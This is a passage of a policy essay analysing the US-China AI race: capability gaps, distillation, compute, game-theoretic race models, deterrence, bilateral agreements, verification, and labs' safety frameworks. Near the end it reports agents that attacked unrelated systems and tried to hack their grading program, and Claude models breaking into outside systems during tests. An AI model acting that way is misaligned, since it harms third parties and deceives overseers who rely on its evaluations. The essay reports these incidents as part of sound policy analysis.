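Other measures give a different impression. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. A percentage gap can be small just because a test has become too easy to separate the best models. Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but they depend on the method. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching a Chinese model to the next American model above it gives a different answer from matching it to the one below. Fitting smooth lines through all the results avoids that problem but hides sudden changes.

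In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek admitted to a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The gap also varies by skill. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that the model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but did much worse in software development, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

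*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and American models. The British and American government testers asked models to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. They switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do.

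| Test | Best American models | Chinese model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 65 | 47 | Qi |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 on average | 17 on average (Kimi K3) | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 6 and 7 | 1 (Kimi K3) | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 (Kimi K3) | UK AISI and CAISI |

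For the claim about a rival, the weakness in software matters more than the strength in mathematics, because laboratories expect to automate coding before other parts of AI research.

### What could China do without American help?

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American company has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

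Chinese laboratories have kept up partly through ingenuity. They have designed models that use only some of their parts for each task, and developed ways to save memory by storing numbers less precisely. American companies have adopted several Chinese techniques, as mtslive acknowledges in *America First*. But efficiency no longer gives China a clear price advantage. On Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01 a task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08.

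The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes how China gets around export controls (CNAS, 2026). Chinese developers obtain more computing power by smuggling chips, making their own and renting machines abroad. They also draw on American work through industrial espionage and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there is "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models (Toner, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger operation in September. Qi notes that the companies haven't publicly confirmed the details. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have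 accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts told Fortune this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

Analysts disagree about how much distillation matters. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models because it lets them copy step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to develop. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) replies that copied answers mostly help a model get started, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write the examples they now copy, though copying is cheaper. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distills models, and so has firsthand knowledge of the practice and a reason to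 understate its importance.

American companies are now trying to block distillation, which may help to show whether Cheung or Beren is right. Chinese models should fall further behind and stay there if Cheung is right, but if Beren is, they should slow down for a while and then recover as companies find other data. The wider gap this autumn fits Cheung's view, but a shortage of chips could also explain it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing both the efforts to block distillation and the chip shortage.

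We can't tell from a gap of seven or nine months what China would do if America stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind when American companies stop. At their present pace, they would catch up in eight months. If half of that pace depends on American models and chips, catching up would take 16 months. Either way, Chinese developers would then have to reach transformative AI without anyone ahead to copy.

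Stealing a finished model would close the gap immediately, but China could do this only because an American company had built the model. The risk of theft is therefore a reason for better security, but it isn't evidence that China would have built the same thing anyway.

So China could very probably keep improving its models alone, but more slowly. The evidence doesn't show that it would soon overtake the United States if American companies kept improving theirs.

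### Would a lead last?

In the past, a better American model also gave Chinese companies a better model to learn from. Qi thinks this may be ending. American companies are making their models harder to copy while using them to develop the next ones, so the leader advances faster and others can copy less of its progress. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought AI's help with research was the most likely main cause.

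A lead can grow quickly if only the leader speeds up. Suppose the follower starts seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader doubles its own. Measured in progress at the old pace, the follower is 19 months behind after one year and 31 after two. But if the follower's AI also doubles its pace, the follower can make up the original seven months of progress in three and a half months. A lasting lead therefore requires the leader to keep accelerating while the follower can't.

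There are good reasons to doubt that the first country to build transformative AI would keep its lead for long. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that the time open models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the leading company has usually moved on to the next generation by then. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

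In a September interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI said that the companies' published figures were not very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. METR's later estimate resolves part of his doubt by showing that research has sped up, but it doesn't show that each improvement will make the next one come faster. Qi expects AI research to be fully automated eventually, but also accepts that chips, energy and diminishing returns could slow the process.

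If the lead is going to last, the gap should widen over several rounds of releases. Otherwise, another Chinese model should close most of it, as Kimi K3 seemed to do in July.

The claim about China is hard to support whether self-improvement makes leads permanent or they remain temporary. If leads become permanent, the United States is much better placed to get one because it has better models and far more chips. If leads are temporary, a Chinese lead would be too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a country with dozens of strong AI competitors, which would make a lead there especially hard to keep. For the claim to hold, China would have to catch up before self-improvement takes off and then become impossible to catch. That could happen if American companies stopped for a long time while China carried on, or if China stole a model at the critical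 moment and had enough chips to use it. Whether racing is the right response to those dangers is a separate question.

### What harm would a Chinese lead do, and to whom?

Chinese AI is already contributing to some of the harm people fear. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford cites a February 2026 analysis that found Russian military developers were adapting Chinese open models for use in Ukraine. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. These problems are serious, but the models involved are behind the frontier. The problems would remain even if the United States built transformative AI first, because an army or a criminal can do a lot of damage with the second-best model.

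To dominate the United States, China would need AI that could overcome American nuclear deterrence, or an economy so far ahead that other countries had to obey China. Nobody knows whether AI could provide either. More plausibly, AI surveillance could make the Chinese Communist Party's rule at home impossible to overthrow, which would be terrible for more than a billion people. But the Party could probably do this with models a year behind America's, so an American lead wouldn't prevent it.

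People in other countries also have to ask how an American lead would affect them. Developers from Japan to Africa are building on Chinese open models, according to Brookings. They can keep using a model they have downloaded even if its maker objects, whereas most of the best American models run only on machines controlled by their makers, who can cut off access.

Chinese commentators emphasize this difference. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) reprints a Chinese translation of a Center for a New American Security report on the dangers of Chinese AI. Its preface responds that the United States can turn payment systems, satellite navigation and software into weapons because the world depends on them, and cites the limits on Russia's access to American software after it invaded Ukraine. A Fudan University (2026) essay on American policy against distillation argues that Washington wants to keep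 global access to AI aligned with American interests. Both sources have an obvious interest in making this argument, but a government in Brazil or Indonesia could reach the same conclusion independently.

Giving models away makes sense for companies that are behind and want customers, but a Chinese company with a decisive lead might keep its best model secret. American leaders also face elections, independent courts and a free press. These are good reasons for people elsewhere to prefer an American lead, even though they can't vote in American elections.

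People in other countries who prefer an American lead to a Chinese one wouldn't necessarily gain from an American sprint. Suppose that without a sprint there is a 12.5% chance of lasting Chinese domination, and that a sprint would replace this with a 40% chance of lasting American domination. A Brazilian who considers American domination only a third as bad would be slightly worse off with the sprint, since a third of 40% is 13.3%. The Brazilian would also share any risk that the American AI itself caused a catastrophe.

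## Whether building faster makes a country safer

If a rival is racing to build transformative AI, building faster makes a country more likely to finish first, but it can also make a disaster more likely, whoever finishes first. Building faster makes the country safer only if the first effect outweighs the second. Politicians often skip this comparison and conclude from the rival's racing alone that their own country must build faster.

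### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random skill level between zero and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

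A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team gives up a little safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI is now more likely to fail. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

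s = μ / (en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, and e and μ both equal to 1, each team's safety level s is one half, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. Neither team wants that, but neither can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster in four races, calculated from their formulas.

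| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

These races become more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Governments can do little about μ, which depends on the technology, but they can affect e. For example, a politician who tells voters that a rival's lead would mean enslavement is encouraging a value of e near 1.

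The model's percentages shouldn't be taken literally. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although an army has little use for a system it can't rely on, however quickly it was built. It also leaves out the option governments have of not racing.

### Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the two assumptions that make it look necessary are true. One assumption is that the first country to have superintelligence could defeat any other, even a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

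If superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack American data centers and chip factories before the United States built it. China might not attack if it didn't understand the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size is hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

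An advantage that large would also have to come from a sudden leap, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. A sudden leap would leave researchers little time to work out how to control the system, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the US government and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

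A supporter of racing can answer this objection by dropping the first assumption and supposing instead that AI strengthens armies gradually. A rival then has less reason to attack, and researchers have more time. But coming second is also much less catastrophic, which removes most of the reason to think racing is necessary.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would. People who think a race is inevitable tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman's argument is incomplete because they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and the size of that risk determines which dilemma the countries are in.

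### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth +10 to a country, losing it is worth −20, and a disaster is worth −100 to each country. If neither country races, both stay at 0. If both race, each wins half the time.

Suppose a country that races alone runs a 10% risk of disaster. If disaster is worth −100 to it and success is worth +10, its expected payoff from racing is −1. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too.

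If the rival races, holding back means a 90% chance of −20 and a 10% chance of −100, or −28 on average. Joining in is worth −5 on average without a disaster and −100 with one, so at a disaster risk of p it is worth −5(1 − p) − 100p. This is better than −28 when p is below about 24%. So even in a trust dilemma, knowing that a rival is racing can be a good reason to race, unless competition makes the race much more dangerous.

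Now suppose the lone racer's risk is 5%. Racing alone is then worth +4.5, so each country would want to race even if it trusted the other completely.

| Average value to one country | Lone racer's risk 10% | Lone racer's risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | −1 | +4.5 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −28 | −24 |
| Both race, with a 15% risk of disaster | −19.25 | −19.25 |
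| Joining a rival's race pays if the two-sided risk is below | 24% | 20% |

The right-hand column shows a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk from both countries racing were above 20%, the game would become chicken instead, and each country would want to race only if the other didn't.

Racing alone stops being worthwhile once the risk of disaster reaches 9.1%. Two officials who agree that China is racing and about how bad losing would be could therefore still disagree about whether trust could ever be enough, because one puts that risk at 5% and the other at 15%.

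Whether racing is worth the risk also depends on how much a country values winning. If it wants only to avoid losing, winning is worth 0, and any risk of disaster makes mutual restraint better than racing alone. If winning is worth +30, racing alone is better at any risk below 23%. Katzke and Futerman assume that countries race for security rather than supremacy, but the White House's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" suggests that it values winning highly.

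Whether a country should join a rival's race also depends on its odds of winning. If the risk is 10% when only one country races, a country that expects to win 80% of two-sided races should join if the two-sided risk is below 31%, while one that expects to win 20% should join only if that risk is below 16%. Better chips and models therefore give the United States more reason than China to join a race the other has started.

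### Does talk of a race create one?

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, whose response leaves both less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race "manufactures one" rather than just describing one that already exists. When one government invests more to keep up, the other sees evidence of aggressive plans and invests more too.

Another argument is that a leader's progress helps its rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

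That example shows how building faster can speed up a rival, but it's weaker evidence that talking about a race does. Companies in both countries want AGI for the money and would pursue it without such talk. Chinese leaders have also heard American politicians talk of a race for years and still don't treat AGI as urgent. Not every rival's program is a response to someone else's, as the secret Soviet expansion of biological weapons showed. Race talk probably makes the competition more hostile and less careful, but dropping it wouldn't end the competition.

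The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in 1978 that security dilemmas are worst when other states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Advanced AI has this problem, since a model that finds software flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. But a government worried about a rival can take other steps that threaten nobody, such as protecting its laboratories from theft, repairing flaws in its power grid and making its nuclear command system harder to hack. Steps like these would make losing the race less harmful. If they changed the value of losing in the worked example from −20 to −5, joining a rival's race would be the better choice only if the two-sided risk were below about 17%.

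### What a lead could buy

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. It can use the time to make its AI safer, and it can bargain with rivals from a position of strength.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leading team more careful. When every team knows the others' skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures how much teams mind a rival winning. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% risk of disaster and a lead of 0.9 leaves a 10% risk.

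How much a real lead would reduce risk depends on how quickly researchers could make AI safer during it. At the rates of progress that Bostrom conjectures for the period just after AGI becomes possible, a leader that started from a 50% risk and used a seven-month lead entirely for safety work would reduce the risk to 32%. A 14-month lead would reduce it to 27%. But if hurrying to gain the extra seven months had raised the initial risk to 60%, the final risk would be 33%, slightly higher than with the shorter lead.

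The leader also has to be willing to stop. Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", which doesn't suggest that he plans to give up a lead. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what they would do if they had AGI a year before China. The leader could hack Chinese projects, seek approval for air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then face a rival with AGI anyway. The essay challenges supporters to say which option a government would really choose. They could answer that it would spend the year on safety. This is a sensible plan, but it only postpones the question of what to do about the rival.

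Bargaining might settle that question, but the most famous precedent is discouraging. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that is behind has reason to negotiate but also to reject any agreement that would keep it behind.

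### The threat of sabotage

A country that expects to lose the race can also try to stop its rival from finishing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that major powers may soon reach a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state that came close to a dominant AI, for example with cyberattacks on its data centers, and this threat would deter states from trying. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks, and suggest ways to keep the standoff stable.

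Such a threat could turn the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example into a trust dilemma. Suppose the lone racer runs a 5% risk from its AI and another 5% risk that the rival's attempt to stop it starts a war as bad as an AI disaster. The combined risk is 9.75%, so racing alone now averages −0.7 and holding back is better. But the threat deters only because ignoring it could start a war between the two countries. Sabotage that only delayed the project would be safer but deter less, because the country could repair the damage and try again.

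*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, and warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack.

In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack. To stop a rival's AI project, it would have to strike first, based on its own judgment of how close the project was to success. The missile gap showed how wrong such judgments can be. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks, but a frightened government might not wait to find out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make war more likely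 in a crisis over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 and called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments then published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet. The two texts match closely on AI, except in what they call it. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English text calls it AI throughout.

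Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also reached an understanding on weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

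| Commitment | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' September texts | Whether the talks could lead to any limits |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Both governments' September texts | What counts as an incident |
| A memorandum on preventing and handling military crises | Xinhua's September list | Its terms, which the two militaries still had to settle |
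| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview in November | What "major" means, and how anyone would check |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other through the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

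None of these commitments limits what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Still, the commitments could make a race less dangerous. An incident channel might keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. In the worked example, cutting the risk of two-sided racing from 20% to 15% would improve each country's average result from −24 to about −19.

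Hassabis doubts that countries will agree on rules for AI, and told Axios, "Just look at climate." But nearly 200 countries have to cooperate to stop global warming, while only a few could afford to build superintelligence soon. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers.

### What inspectors could check

Katzke and Futerman think countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. Building it with current methods would require enormous data centers, which countries can see by satellite without learning any secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks.

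Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and businesses both use everywhere, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on AI in general to fail. They are more optimistic about a treaty on superintelligence, because it would be a distinct project that no economy yet depended on and countries could keep its data centers separate from those that run military AI.

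But companies now build their most advanced models to sell, often in data centers much like the ones that serve their customers. A data center is as easy to photograph from above as a missile launcher, but the photographs may not show what it is used for, as with a weapons laboratory. Inspectors would probably need to enter the buildings or rely on chips that record the kind of work the chips do.

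Limits on computing power could at least slow down a country that cheats. Suppose a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips 100 days to train. A country that could hide only 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days, which would give inspectors nearly three years to find them. If researchers found a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computing power, the hidden chips could do it in 100 days. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such improvements would make control harder, as would methods for spreading training across many small sites. Chinese companies have already stayed fairly close to American ones with far fewer chips, so any limit would have to fall over time.

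Inspections don't have to be perfect, because a country needs only enough confidence that its rival is holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration of their trust dilemma, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for being left behind, so 11% confidence is enough. In the worked example, where the risk is 10% for a lone racer and 15% for a two-sided race, a country should hold back only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too. If those risks were 20% and 30%, it would need to be only 17% sure. Good evidence that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore do more to sustain a treaty than better satellite monitoring.

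Even the 90% standard may be achievable. If a government is initially 70% sure that its rival is complying, and inspectors would catch a secret project four times out of five, an inspection that finds nothing should raise its confidence to 92%.

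## Companies that build AI because others will

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the laboratory that the two men and several others founded in December 2015.

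Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so Altman was proposing to compete with people who already worried about AI. In 2011 Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had called AI his number one risk for the century. Hassabis has said he imagined that researchers nearing AGI would stop pushing for better performance and study their systems in detail. His plan requires a developer far enough ahead to stop, and each new competitor makes such a lead less likely. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they meant to be more careful than the rest. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, have since started AI companies of their own.

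*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. This is true only if others will build powerful AI anyway, the company is safer than they are, and the harm from any speedup it causes doesn't outweigh the benefit of its care. Its place at the frontier should also give it some influence over its rivals.

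### How much speeding up would cancel the benefit

Suppose the first transformative AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if an ordinary company builds it and a 10% chance if a careful company does. If a careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 16.7%. But suppose also that safety research cuts every developer's risk by a tenth each year. If the extra competition makes the AI arrive 21 months earlier, the lost research time cancels the benefit of the careful company joining.

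| Careful company's risk | Rivals' risk once it has joined | Overall risk | Speeding up that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 16.7% | 21 months |
| 10% | 18% | 15.3% | 30 months |
| 18% | 20% | 19.3% | 4 months |
| 18% | 18% | 18% | 12 months |

In the second and fourth rows, the careful company persuades its rivals to cut their own risk by a tenth. A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals does more good by persuading them to do this than by finishing first.

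### Would others build it anyway?

Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that others would build superintelligence because its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and more and more groups are trying. They thought that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

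Any single company is very probably right that others will build AI if it doesn't. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its American rivals would have models about as good within months, and Chinese companies perhaps within a year.

It is much less clear that AI would arrive anyway if the leading companies stopped as a group, since each cites the others as its reason for carrying on. OpenAI's leaders suggested in a 2023 post that the main projects could agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants governments and companies to slow development down. Both companies therefore believe that no single company can prevent AI, but that companies acting together can affect how fast it arrives.

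### Is the careful company safer, and does it speed up the others?

Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. It was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same.

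The same essay also has evidence that the leading companies share their worst problem. Amodei describes an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In its September 2026 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. If every company trains its models in similar ways, the careful company's figure in the example may be closer to 18% than to 10%.

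Founders also make this comparison themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic can't all be the safest developer, but the founders of each had reasons to think theirs would be. Häggström considers Amodei highly intelligent, but warns that intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning. He suspects that glory and ambition tempt Amodei more than money does.

Anthropic moved cautiously at first. It had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and didn't release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and set off the commercial race. This is mixed evidence on whether restraint works. Holding Claude back didn't prevent the race, but the company that started it also saw itself as careful.

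Anthropic's restraint didn't last. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum post, Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never firmly promised this in public, and others remember the company saying only that it would stay at the frontier. By September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which makes it hard to argue that the company is merely keeping up.

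*The Checklist*, an essay on safety plans written from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Researchers can't study how a powerful model deceives its testers without access to one. But a company only needs to be near the frontier for this, not necessarily ahead of other companies.

Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here". A leading company is better able to get others to adopt good practices, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". The further ahead a company is, the less plausibly it can claim that others would have built the same thing at the same time. A mid-ranking company can truthfully make that claim, but it has less influence on the others.

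### What a place at the frontier has bought

OpenAI gave an early version of the argument from influence in its 2018 charter, where it said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Amodei adds that a company can influence others through hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

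Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed, and note that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Although he is critical of Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz gives it credit for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

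Anthropic may be claiming too much credit for other companies' safety policies. The British government asked leading companies to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised safety frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. Other companies probably modeled their documents on Anthropic's, but they were also responding partly to government pressure.

Anthropic also reports that its larger hopes failed. It had expected that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial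 finished.

### Clauses about rivals

If careful companies must stay at the frontier, they cannot accept any safeguard that would make them fall behind. All three companies have written some form of that condition into their safety frameworks.

| Company and date | What rivals do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Loosen its own restrictions |
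| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without "equivalent" safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organizations don't adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | "Adjust our requirements" |
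| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals don't adopt the strongest safeguards | Carry on without those safeguards, unless it has a clear lead |

Google DeepMind's stated reason was that safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers have them. That is truer of some safeguards than others. If one company's model will help a terrorist design a virus, the terrorist can use that model even if every other company's model refuses. But a company's precautions against losing control of its own system reduce that danger whatever other companies do.

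OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised first to confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed" and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats such as advanced AI. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

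The third condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a reckless company releases a model that creates a 5% risk of disaster. Another company could relax its safeguards, add one percentage point to that risk, and reasonably call the increase small compared with what was already there. If four companies did this, their small increases would together add nearly as much risk as the first company created.

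Two companies with such clauses can't start a decline in safeguards by themselves, because each waits for someone else to weaken theirs first. It takes one serious competitor with weak safeguards to start the decline, and there has usually been one.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing alone

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

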